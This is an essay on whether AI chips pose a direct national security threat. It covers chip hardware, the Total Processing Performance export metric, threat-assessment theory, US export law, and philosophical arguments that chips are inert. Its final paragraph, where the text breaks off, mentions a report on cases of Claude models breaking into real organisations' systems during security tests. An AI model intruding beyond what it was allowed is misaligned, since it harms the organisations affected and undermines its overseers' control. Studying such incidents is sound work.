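# Whether AI chips and computing hardware pose a direct national security threat

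## What an AI chip is and what it needs in order to do anything

An artificial intelligence (AI) chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once. Companies and governments use these chips to build and run AI models, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and self-steering drones. The American company Nvidia leads the market, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China on national security grounds. People in the industry disagree about whether the chips themselves endanger anyone, and two of the best-known people in the debate run companies with a financial stake in the answer.

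On 20 January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, told an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos that letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China was "crazy". "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for business customers, and better chips would make those developers stronger rivals. It seems to have lost little business to them so far. Amodei claimed that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese developer, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). But he also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because Microsoft and Nvidia had announced plans two months earlier to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, as eWeek's *Davos 2026*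 (2026) noted.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the comparison between graphics processors (GPUs) and nuclear weapons while speaking as a guest on a Stanford University course in May 2026. "That analogy is stupid," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own family, which he would not do with atomic bombs. Nvidia loses revenue whenever the US government blocks a sale.

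Amodei and Huang were talking about rather different hardware. Most of the billion owners Huang mentioned presumably have a graphics card in a home computer, whereas Amodei was objecting to the sale of a 700-watt part for data centres.

### What the chip does

Nvidia's AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw the images in video games, and are still called GPUs. Drawing an image means doing the same simple calculation for many points, so engineers gave the GPU thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. An ordinary central processor (CPU) has a few versatile units instead.

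AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. They mainly multiply grids of numbers together, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study. Each entry in the resulting grid comes from multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products, and engineers call one multiplication plus one addition a multiply-accumulate. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits that handle whole grids at once. The first version multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third. The result has sixteen entries, each requiring four multiply-accumulates, so the circuit did 64 in one tick of the chip's clock. The circuit does the same multiplication whether the numbers come from a weather forecast or a radar image.

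### Data-centre chips, export versions and embedded modules

Most of the export debate concerns data-centre accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200. The two chips do arithmetic at the same speed, but the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's datasheet, and the H200 has 141, according to Nvidia's product page. Each can draw up to 700 watts. Manufacturers build H200s into servers that hold four or eight of them.

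The H20 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US rules on sales to China. It does arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the H200's speed, but Nvidia left much of the rest unchanged. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists its memory as 96 gigabytes, more than an H100 has. The links between H20s are as fast as those between H200s, carrying 900 gigabytes a second according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*.

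An embedded module is a small, cheap computer with an AI chip, designed to go inside a robot, camera or vehicle. Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX measures 70 by 45 millimetres, smaller than a credit card, and has its processor and memory on one board. In 2022, Nvidia gave the 16-gigabyte version a bulk price of $599 and a power draw of 10 to 25 watts, and suggested using it in drones and handheld devices.

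### From chip to working system

An H200 cannot do anything on its own. The *NPU V7.1 Datasheet*, which covers a small accelerator from a Columbia University course, describes the device as "auxiliary" and states that a master system has to control it and receive its output. In a data centre that system is the server, which contains CPUs to load the data and hand out the work, along with storage, power supplies and cooling. The server also links chips so that they can hold a model too large for one chip's memory. GPT-3, an older language model from OpenAI, consists of 175 billion numbers, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is too much for one H200, but three linked ones can hold it. An embedded module is closer to complete because it has its own CPU, and it works once it has a power source, a camera and software.

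The biggest jobs need a cluster, meaning many servers that operate as one machine. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that large-scale AI work often takes thousands of chips in a single data centre. Ten thousand H200s can draw seven megawatts, excluding cooling. The servers also need a fast network, since the chips must keep exchanging partial results. Without a network, the owner has many separate computers that can each run a model of moderate size but cannot build a large one together. A slow network is less of a problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, an earlier export version with slower links between chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how its engineers reorganised the division of work among the chips to compensate.

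An AI chip also needs programming software. Nvidia supplies a framework called CUDA, which includes libraries of ready-made AI routines and turns a request such as "multiply these two grids" into instructions for thousands of arithmetic units. A buyer without CUDA or a substitute would have to write one before using the hardware, which is a big job even for chipmakers. By 2025 the best chip from Nvidia's rival AMD was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's best at 16-bit arithmetic, yet Nvidia continued to dominate the market. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of Nvidia's success to CUDA, which they judge to be more efficient than AMD's equivalent and supported by more programs, though they did not study the software in detail.

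With all this in place, the system can multiply numbers, but it needs a model to answer a question. In practice, a model is a file of numbers called the model weights. The same machine can translate Mandarin with one set of weights and pick out vehicles in video with another. An owner who has no weights can download a set that a developer has published or train new ones, which takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Governments find data, algorithms and trained models hard to control because anyone who has a copy can pass it on and still have it. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are much easier to keep from a particular user because they are physical objects.

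Last, the system needs a task. A loaded model sits idle until it receives a request. The request may come from a person or from an AI agent, a model that an operator has set up to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Few people need to be involved, because an operator can run many copies of one model at once and agents can hand work to other agents.

### Training and inference

Training is the process that produces the weights, which start out as more or less random numbers. The chips run a batch of examples through the model and measure how far its output is from the right answer. They then calculate whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and adjust all the weights accordingly. This cycle repeats over an enormous body of text or images. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, without changing the weights.

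Engineers count computing work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, for example, would take one H200 about 32 years at its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At peak speed, a thousand H200s would need twelve days, and a thousand H20s would need 78. Real clusters run well below peak speed, but the proportions still show why training calls for clusters, and why a developer with weakened chips can finish the same run by using more of them or taking longer.

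In inference, memory often matters more than arithmetic, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each new piece of text. In tests that Nvidia labels preliminary, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, 1.9 times as fast as the H100, although it does arithmetic no faster. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 70 gigabytes, which leaves 10 gigabytes for requests in progress on an H100 and 71 on an H200. Nvidia ran 32 requests at a time on the H200 and only 8 on the H100. The H20 has larger and faster memory than the H100, so it should be better at inference than its arithmetic speed suggests.

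### Export licences and Total Processing Performance

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. Where the law requires one, the seller applies, and officials consider the item, the buyer and the intended use before approving the sale, attaching conditions or refusing. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released that October, introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips and on computers that contain them. From then on, sellers needed a licence to send the listed items to China, as Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* explains. The US government has since revised the rules several times. In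 December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, the decision Amodei attacked at Davos.

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS relies largely on a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

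The 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate consists of two operations. Manufacturers normally count both already, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. Longer numbers are more precise but take more circuitry, so a chip typically does half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out that difference. The H200 does 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 990 trillion at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 15,832 or 15,840, a difference due only to rounding. If a chip's TPP does vary with bit length, the highest value is used.

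A chip's advertised speed can be double the speed that counts under the US rule. If at least two of every four numbers in a grid are zero, recent Nvidia chips can skip the zeros and finish in half the time. Nvidia often advertises this doubled, "sparse" speed, but the rule counts only the "dense" speed, with no skipping. The H200 page lists the sparse speed, 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. Lenovo Press lists both speeds, and the dense one is 1,979 trillion.

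| Chip | Dense operations per second at 8 bits (trillions) | TPP | Memory | Memory speed (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 terabytes |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 terabytes |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 50 | 400 | 16 GB | 0.1 terabytes |

An H200 therefore has almost seven times the TPP of an H20 and about forty times that of the module. Nvidia deliberately kept the H20's TPP, 2,368, just below 2,400, one of the thresholds in the US rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the TPP of the B300, at the top of Nvidia's 2025 range, at 3.54 times that of the H200, or roughly 140 times that of the module. TPP can also change for a single piece of hardware. Nvidia later released a software update that lets the same Orin NX run at 78 trillion dense operations a second, which raised its TPP from 400 to 624 with no change to the hardware.

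TPP measures only one chip's arithmetic performance. By that measure, forty Orin NX modules equal one H200. But they are far worse for training a large model, because each has only 16 gigabytes of memory and, according to Nvidia's specifications, a built-in network port thousands of times slower than the links between H200s. For steering a small drone, the Orin NX is the better choice, because the drone can carry a 25-watt module but not a server.

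## What makes a threat to national security direct

Whether any of these chips threatens a country depends on who has it. The American political scientist J. David Singer put the general point as a formula in 1958, in a paper on Cold War disarmament:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability is the harm another state could do, and intent is its will to do it. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* identifies a paper by Singer as the apparent source of a rule that defence analysts still use, which multiplies estimates of the two. If either estimate is zero, so is the threat. Singer wanted to reduce capability by having states hand their weapons to the United Nations. As Greenhough points out, the Cold War threat ended instead when the Soviet Union collapsed and the intent disappeared, though thousands of warheads remained.

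Wendt's *Constructing International Politics* (1995) observed that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because Britain is a friend. Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent, so if capability is just the number of warheads, Washington must rate North Korea's intent more than a hundred times as high as Britain's to produce that ranking. It probably does, since its rating of Britain's intent is close to zero.

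Whether a chip is a threat likewise depends on who holds it. An H200 in a British university adds nothing to the threat the United States faces, but an identical H200 in a Chinese weapons laboratory adds something. At Davos, Amodei named both a weapon and its holder, North Korea, while Huang's reply dealt only with the object.

The buyer of a chip may not be the one who ends up with it. According to *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, an essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank that favours chip export controls, American companies reliably obeyed the pre-2022 rules against selling to China's military, but resellers inside China got the chips to the military anyway.

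Intent is also hard to judge. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo quotes a US ambassador to China who spoke of "a question mark" over Chinese intentions, and Chinese officials who saw American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". Even a state that wants only to defend itself can look threatening. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of Britain before the First World War, which needed a large navy to protect its shipping. That navy could also seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel, whatever the British intended.

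### When intent changes and the hardware stays

Even if a seller correctly judges a buyer to be friendly, the buyer may no longer be friendly a few years later. "Minds can be changed, new leaders can come to power," Jervis wrote, and no government can bind its successors.

Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) recounts an extreme case. In the 1970s the United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighters, arguably the best in the world at the time, because Washington regarded the Shah as a steadfast ally. Revolutionaries overthrew him in 1979. The new government talked about selling the aircraft back but never did, and that November students seized the US embassy. Iran later flew the F-14s against Iraq, and by some estimates they shot down more than 160 aircraft. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them torn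 apart so that no components could reach Iran. One analyst believes about ten of Iran's were still operational when the 2026 conflict began, 47 years after the revolution.

The United States could not recall the fighters it had sold to Iran, but it could embargo spare parts. Iran kept only 20 to 30 flying during the war with Iraq and stripped many of the others for components. AI chips need much less maintenance than fighters, so a similar embargo would probably have less effect. Chips become obsolete as faster ones appear, but models already trained on them remain usable.

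If a sale were a threat whenever the buyer might later turn hostile, no country could safely sell anything useful to anybody. Wendt replied to a similar argument about war that "possibility is not probability". A revolution in Britain, for example, is possible but unlikely. A reasonable middle course is for the seller to estimate the buyer's intent over the hardware's working life, which is years for an AI chip and can be decades for a fighter jet.

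### Five routes from chip to harm

An AI chip can contribute to harm in at least five ways, and the dangerous party is not always the chip's owner.

1. Tampered hardware. A manufacturer or spy agency could hide a function in a chip that lets an outsider watch its owner or switch the chip off. In 2025 the Chinese government told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, citing security concerns. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, thinks it more likely that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and press for access to better chips.
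2. Component of a weapon. A drone might carry an embedded module that recognises a vehicle in the camera image and steers towards it.
3. Tool for military research and planning. CSIS cites a *Wall Street Journal* review of procurement records which found that China's top nuclear weapons research institute had repeatedly bought American GPUs. Weapons designers can use such chips for simulations, and the chips need never leave the laboratory.
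4. Means of training and running dangerous models. An attacker could use a cluster to run many copies of a model that breaks into computer networks.
5. Source of national strength. Chips can make a country richer and more technically advanced, which helps it to pay for and equip its armed forces later. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20 per cent at most. Khawam reports that he gave the shortage of compute as the main reason.

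Politicians who want tighter controls tend to stress the military uses of chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) lists command and control, surveillance, cyber operations, nuclear weapons development and autonomous weapons. It does not list tampering, which is unsurprising in a statement about American chip exports.

### Four tests of directness

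Singer's formula gives the size of a threat and leaves open how direct it is. A rival's economic growth may be a large threat and a very indirect one. Four tests help to separate the two:

- Closeness: how few further decisions people must make between having the object and doing the harm.
- Uplift: how much more someone can do with the object than with the best substitute available. If the harm would happen anyway, uplift is low.
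- Difficulty of replacement: how hard it is to get an equivalent elsewhere, in the quantity needed, after one seller refuses.
- Harmful share: how much of the object's normal use is harmful.

The table applies them to five objects held by a hostile state. A "high" score always suggests a more direct threat. The scores are rough judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Object | Closeness | Uplift | Difficulty of replacement | Harmful share |
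|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army rifle | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Enriched uranium (reactor fuel) | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Ammonium nitrate fertiliser | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Steel | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| AI chip (data-centre type) | Low | Medium | High | Low |

A soldier with a loaded rifle only has to decide to fire to cause harm. Rating the rifle's harmful share as high is debatable, because soldiers fire most of their rounds at practice targets, but they are practising to shoot people. A hunting rifle would have a lower harmful share. Both are easy to replace, since many countries make rifles.

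The uranium scores depend on the degree of enrichment. A government with reactor fuel would have to enrich it much further, build a bomb and decide to use it. Weapons-grade uranium needs no further enrichment, and far less of its normal use is peaceful.

Someone has to turn fertiliser into a bomb and plant it, and a bomb maker who cannot get ammonium nitrate can use other explosives. Fertiliser can also do great harm without any hostile decision, as in August 2020, when a store of ammonium nitrate exploded in the port of Beirut and killed more than 200 people. Singer's formula would put that threat at zero because nobody intended an attack. Safety rules deal with such hazards, and an AI chip in a warehouse poses nothing comparable.

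Steel scores lowest on every test, although no modern army could fight without it. It scores low on uplift and difficulty of replacement only because most countries can buy equally good steel elsewhere, which may stop being true in wartime. Jervis lists the fear of losing essential supplies among the reasons Japan expanded into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

The AI chip's row is the easiest to dispute. The chip scores low on closeness because its owner still has to assemble a cluster, obtain a model, give it a task and act on the output. An embedded module already inside an armed drone would score much higher, since the drone's designers have made most of those decisions.

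Uplift depends on the job. Khawam describes Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative, as performing significantly worse than Nvidia's. A developer training one of the largest models would notice the difference, but someone running a small model might not. The "medium" rating for uplift is a compromise between these cases.

American AI chips have become easier for China to replace over time. Researchers at Georgetown University, whose work CSIS cites, examined 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. China now makes its own chips, but not enough of them. According to Khawam, the US rule of January 2026 would let China import nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, roughly twice what its factories were likely to produce that year. Chinese factories can therefore probably supply a laboratory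 that needs a few hundred chips, but not the country's whole AI industry. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that export controls on hardware bring marginal short-term benefits and may be counterproductive overall.

The low share of harmful uses depends on treating chatbots, translation and image recognition as harmless. Every commercial use in China could be considered harmful if a rival's growing strength is a harm in itself, but that standard would also make most of China's steel use harmful.

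Closeness and harmful share describe how people use an object, while uplift and difficulty of replacement describe what a seller achieves by withholding it. A rifle scores high on closeness and harmful share, and a chip scores low on both. Yet refusing to sell a hundred thousand chips may achieve a good deal, while refusing to sell a rifle achieves little if the buyer can easily get one elsewhere.

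### Where US law puts AI chips

US law controls exports of weapons and AI chips through separate systems. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department licenses weapons exports using the United States Munitions List and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers dual-use items, which it defines as having civilian uses as well as uses in war, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists these items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips. As Cremean explains, American goods that are not on this list may still need an export licence because of the buyer or the intended use.

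*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists nuclear materials as a further category, so the army rifle, the uranium and the AI chip in the table each fall into a different legal category.

Under the 2018 Act, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, an item restricted on national security grounds must be one that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", to the detriment of US national security. An official can conclude this without finding that the item itself is dangerous. "Potential" covers more than weapons, since a computer that speeds up aircraft design adds to it. Another clause directs controls towards items "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat", which also ties the threat to how the item is used. Congress had already used the "military potential" standard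 in the Export Administration Act of 1979, long before AI chips were sold.

Two of the four tests have rough counterparts in the 2018 Act. A "significant contribution" is close to uplift, and the replacement test resembles the Act's statement that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when foreign sellers widely offer the same item. The Act also directs the government to consider the effect on the US economy before restricting exports, and to restrict them only as far as necessary. But the military-potential standard does not depend on how many decisions separate the item from the harm, or on how much of its normal use is peaceful. The government could therefore lawfully require a licence for a GPU even if Huang is right that it is nothing like an atomic bomb.

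Congress can also move an item from one system to the other even if the item itself has not changed. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and transferred them from the Commerce Department to the State Department, because members feared that technology was leaking to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would apply only part of the arms-sales system to AI chips. The committee's statement calls the chips "dual-use technologies", and Commerce would continue to license them. For chips such as the H200, Congress would get 30 days' notice of a proposed sale to China and a chance to block it, a procedure taken from the 1976 arms law. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to stop arms sales under that law, none successful.

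## The argument that a chip is inert without software and people

US law lets officials restrict a chip because of what its buyer could do with it. A common objection is that this puts the restriction in the wrong place, because a chip does nothing until somebody supplies software and a task. In full, this inertness argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A chip only executes the software that someone has loaded onto it.
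2. Harm also takes data, electricity and a person who decides to use the system harmfully.
3. Something that can do nothing without such additions is not a direct threat.

Conclusion: the threat lies in the software and its users, so governments should control those and leave the chips alone.

Chip sellers usually make only part of this argument. Nvidia said in May 2024 that its products were "general purpose platforms intended for socially beneficial purposes" and that it required customers to obey US law, including its limits on use. When one of its Jetson Orin modules was found in a Russian missile, Nvidia said the modules "are not designed for military purposes" and that it cannot track products after selling them, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. Both statements leave responsibility for harmful use with the user. The commentator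 Fred Zhang goes further in Pearls and Irritations' *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us*. He thinks AI chips are closer to engines than to warheads, and groups them with steel, electricity and satellite imagery.

According to Tom's Hardware, Huang also said at Stanford that the Chinese military would avoid American AI technology, much as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. He would not need that prediction if the inertness of chips were enough to show that they pose no security threat.

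The claim that a chip executes only what someone has loaded onto it is true of a chip that matches its datasheet. A tampered chip might also contain a function that its owner never loaded and doesn't know about. With that exception, the claim is sound, and the disputes are over the rest of the argument.

### Neutral tools

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the most explicit defence of the idea that tools are morally neutral in a 2014 paper named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller reconstructs his reasoning in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*. If an object contained a moral value, people could find it by examining the object. They cannot, so objects contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of some state of affairs that motivates people to act, and a piece of metal does not endorse anything.

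An H200 seems to fit this account well. Nobody could work out from its datasheet whether the chip will translate novels or simulate warheads.

Miller says that philosophers of technology widely reject Pitt's view. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) objects that a list of physical properties leaves out what an artefact is for. A purely physical description of a gas chamber would mention walls and pipes but omit its purpose, which historians can establish from evidence. Heyndels also distinguishes an object's intended function from its actual function, and argues that harmful functions count even if the designer never intended them. Nvidia's statement about the Jetson modules concerns only their intended function, which differs from the function a module has inside a missile.

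Even if Pitt is right that objects have no values of their own, his thesis supports the inertness argument less than it appears to. The two factors in Singer's formula, capability and intent, don't depend on whether an object has values. A rifle in an enemy's hands is just as dangerous if it is morally neutral.

### Free choices and the causal chain

The philosophy of law offers a more useful defence. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré studied how courts trace a harm to the person responsible. When one person creates a situation that a second person exploits to do harm, courts normally relieve the first of criminal responsibility if the second's act is "free, deliberate, and informed" and the two are not working together. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes the passage and notes that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, adopted it in the case of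 Simon Kennedy.

Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who paid him, injected himself and died. A court convicted Kennedy of manslaughter in 1997 and sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Kennedy, Simon*. The House of Lords later overturned the conviction, ruling that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely injects the drug, as the Court of Appeal recounted in *R v Burgess* (2008).

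A company that sells chips to a weapons designer looks even less responsible than Kennedy, who had filled the syringe, because the designer still has to write software, assemble a system and choose a target. The principle also seems to match how people ordinarily think about causes. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* reviews psychological experiments and concludes that they support the weight Hart and Honoré gave to human choice.

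But courts do not apply the principle consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* discusses a government department that takes young offenders to the seaside, where they vandalise some yachts. A court may hold the department responsible in a civil case, even though the offenders chose to do the damage, because their behaviour was so predictable. The philosopher Joel Feinberg concluded from such cases that the more predictable a voluntary act is, the less likely it is to break the causal chain, and *Novus Actus and Beyond* adopts this rule in part. Under that rule, a distributor who sells H200s to a bank could disclaim responsibility for a later military use, but one who knowingly sells them to a nuclear weapons laboratory probably could not.

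The seller can also argue that a chip sale gives the buyer an opportunity to build a weapon, but not a reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people bear more of the risk for actions they give others a reason to take than for actions they merely make possible.

But Kennedy's case also shows that this settles little about export controls. E-Law Resources' *R v Kennedy* records that the trial court had also convicted him of supplying a class A drug, and that the Lords considered only manslaughter. Selling heroin remained a crime even though the seller had not, in law, caused the death. Governments restrict the supply of many things without treating the supplier as the cause of every harm that follows. Export licensing is one such restriction, so a chipmaker may have to apply for a licence even if it is innocent of what its customers do.

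### Causes that are not enough by themselves

The inertness argument holds that because a chip cannot do harm alone, the threat lies elsewhere. The philosopher J. L. Mackie explained in a paper what is wrong with this inference.

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient, because without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place, the house would not have caught fire. Nor was it necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have started a fire too. It was one part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient, and the rest of the set would not have started the fire without it. Mackie called this an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, where A is the short circuit and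 P is the fire:

P happens if and only if (A and X) or Y happens

X is everything else in the set, such as the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler. Y is all the other ways a fire could start. Neither A nor X is enough for P on its own.

Suppose AI agents carry out a large wave of computer break-ins. The agents need a cluster of chips, along with model weights, electricity and instructions. Other means, such as hiring a great many human hackers, could produce the same break-ins. The inertness argument is right that the chips alone are insufficient, but they are still a cause in the same sense as the short circuit.

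A file of model weights on a disk is as inert as an H200 chip in its box, and an operator's instructions have no effect without weights and chips. If chips posed no threat because they need other components, the same would be true of software, and governments would have nothing left to control. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to single out software and users as the threat.

Mackie's account, however, counts far too many things as causes, including the data centre's cooling water. Hart and Honoré addressed this problem by observing that people who ask for a cause want to know what was abnormal. An investigator wouldn't blame a house fire on the oxygen in the air, but might well blame a factory fire on oxygen that leaked into a room kept oxygen-free to prevent fires.

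Export controls complicate that test. An H200 in a Chinese laboratory is unremarkable if anyone may sell it there, but unusual if the law forbids the sale. A ban would therefore make it more natural to blame the chip, so that blame cannot justify the ban. A better guide is whether the buyer has many other ways to do the same harm, which the uplift test in the previous section measures. If so, withholding the chips achieves little.

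### Rifles, missiles and normal use

The premise that an object is not a direct threat if it needs something else to work would also exclude some obvious weapons. A rifle needs a cartridge and someone to fire it. A missile cannot launch without fuel, but a government that found 500 unfueled missiles across the border would still call them a threat.

Defenders of chip sales can reply that weapons and chips differ in their normal use. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* observes that guns are "much more biased toward killing people than, say, pillows", even though both have been used to kill. A missile needs only fuel and a target and has few uses except as a weapon, whereas a chip needs much more before it can do harm, and most owners use their chips for harmless purposes.

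This is a good reply, but it abandons the premise that a chip is inert. It relies instead on how close the chip is to harm and how people usually use it. The reply also works better for chips in general than for any particular sale. An export official can infer very little about one buyer from the habits of a billion GPU owners, and a buyer that designs warheads may well normally use its GPUs for that work.

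Designers can also build a preference for some uses into an object. In a famous example from 1980, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road system, had ordered unusually low bridges over the Long Island parkways so that buses could not pass underneath. According to Winner, this kept Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport from reaching the beaches. Historians have disputed the story, as both Miller and Heyndels acknowledge. Pitt responded by asking where anyone could point to the value on a bridge's blueprint, since the height of the arch is one number among many.

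By Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if its function serves that value, the function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The H200 does not embody a military purpose, because fast arithmetic and large memory have plenty of civilian justifications. The H20 is different. Nvidia slowed it to stay under an American export threshold, and no customer wanted a slower chip. Pitt could find the resulting speed on the datasheet. The limit exists because of US security policy, much as Winner thought the low bridges existed because of Moses's prejudice. So one of the clearest political choices in any AI chip is a restriction on its use.

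Ordinary data-centre chips probably suit governments and big companies better than lone criminals, because training a large model takes thousands of chips and megawatts of power. This affects who can use the chips but does not determine what they use them for.

### Controlling the scarce part

Even if chips, software and people are all necessary, a government still has to choose which to control. The argument that a chip is inert without software and people supports controlling those two, but model weights are easy to copy and no government can control another government's intentions.

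Safeguards built into a model do not help much once its weights are public. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), a guest commentary opposing large-scale chip exports, points out that a buyer with enough chips can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. It adds that most of the more capable open models are Chinese, so Washington could not have attached conditions to them. Licensing models rather than chips would face the same difficulty with any model that is already public.

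The alternative is to control the limiting input, the ingredient in shortest supply. Take an attacker who wants to run many copies of a model the size of GPT-3. Each copy needs three H200s, which can draw 2.1 kilowatts between them, leaving aside the rest of the server and the cooling. The number of copies is the smaller of two figures:

copies = min(H200s ÷ 3, kilowatts ÷ 2.1)

The formula omits the weights because one weights file can supply any number of running copies. With 3,000 chips and 5,000 kilowatts, the attacker has enough chips for 1,000 running copies and enough power for about 2,380, so chips are the limiting input. Halving the chips cuts the number of running copies to 500. Halving the power, or deleting all but one weights file, leaves it at 1,000.

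Amodei makes this sort of argument when he calls chips "the single greatest bottleneck" to powerful AI, a remark quoted in Pearls and Irritations. There is good evidence that chips have been a bottleneck for China. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024. AI Frontiers put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips at 805,000, far below what Chinese customers wanted, and noted that Huawei's own published schedule did not have it matching the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

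The argument fails if something else is scarcer than chips. If the attacker in the example had only 1,050 kilowatts, power would limit the number of copies to 500, and seizing half the chips would make no difference. This kind of failure is more common with small jobs. Someone who wants to run a single copy needs three H200s, which almost any government could get. That person is likely to lack a good enough model or the skill to use it.

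It also fails if the buyer can find substitutes, including better software. Engineers who compress the model to fit on one chip can run three times as many copies without buying more hardware. Zhang puts Chinese accelerators at about 40 per cent of Nvidia's performance, so two and a half of them could roughly replace one Nvidia chip if the buyer could get enough and link them together. He adds that refusing to sell encourages the buyer to develop a substitute. His main example is satellite navigation, where China built its own BeiDou system after Europe pushed it out of Galileo. But he concedes that the largest AI models may be harder to replicate than the earlier technologies, and most of his examples concern a single national system rather than a component that an industry needs by the million.

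Leaks are a third problem. AI Frontiers cites reports that smugglers took between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. By late 2025, ByteDance and Alibaba were also renting large numbers of US chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, so the chips never had to enter China.

AI Frontiers recommends that American companies rent out chips in data centres at home or in closely allied countries. A cloud provider can check who its customers are, look for signs of forbidden work and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. This should appeal to supporters of the inertness argument because it controls use, but it depends on the provider keeping possession of the chips. Nvidia says that it cannot track a product after the sale. If so, it cannot supervise how the product is used either. If the harm lies in the use, the sale may be the last chance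 for the seller or its government to influence that use.

### When nobody decides to do the harm

The remaining premise is that harm requires a person who decides to use the system harmfully. This became harder to believe in 2026. In September of that year, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests.

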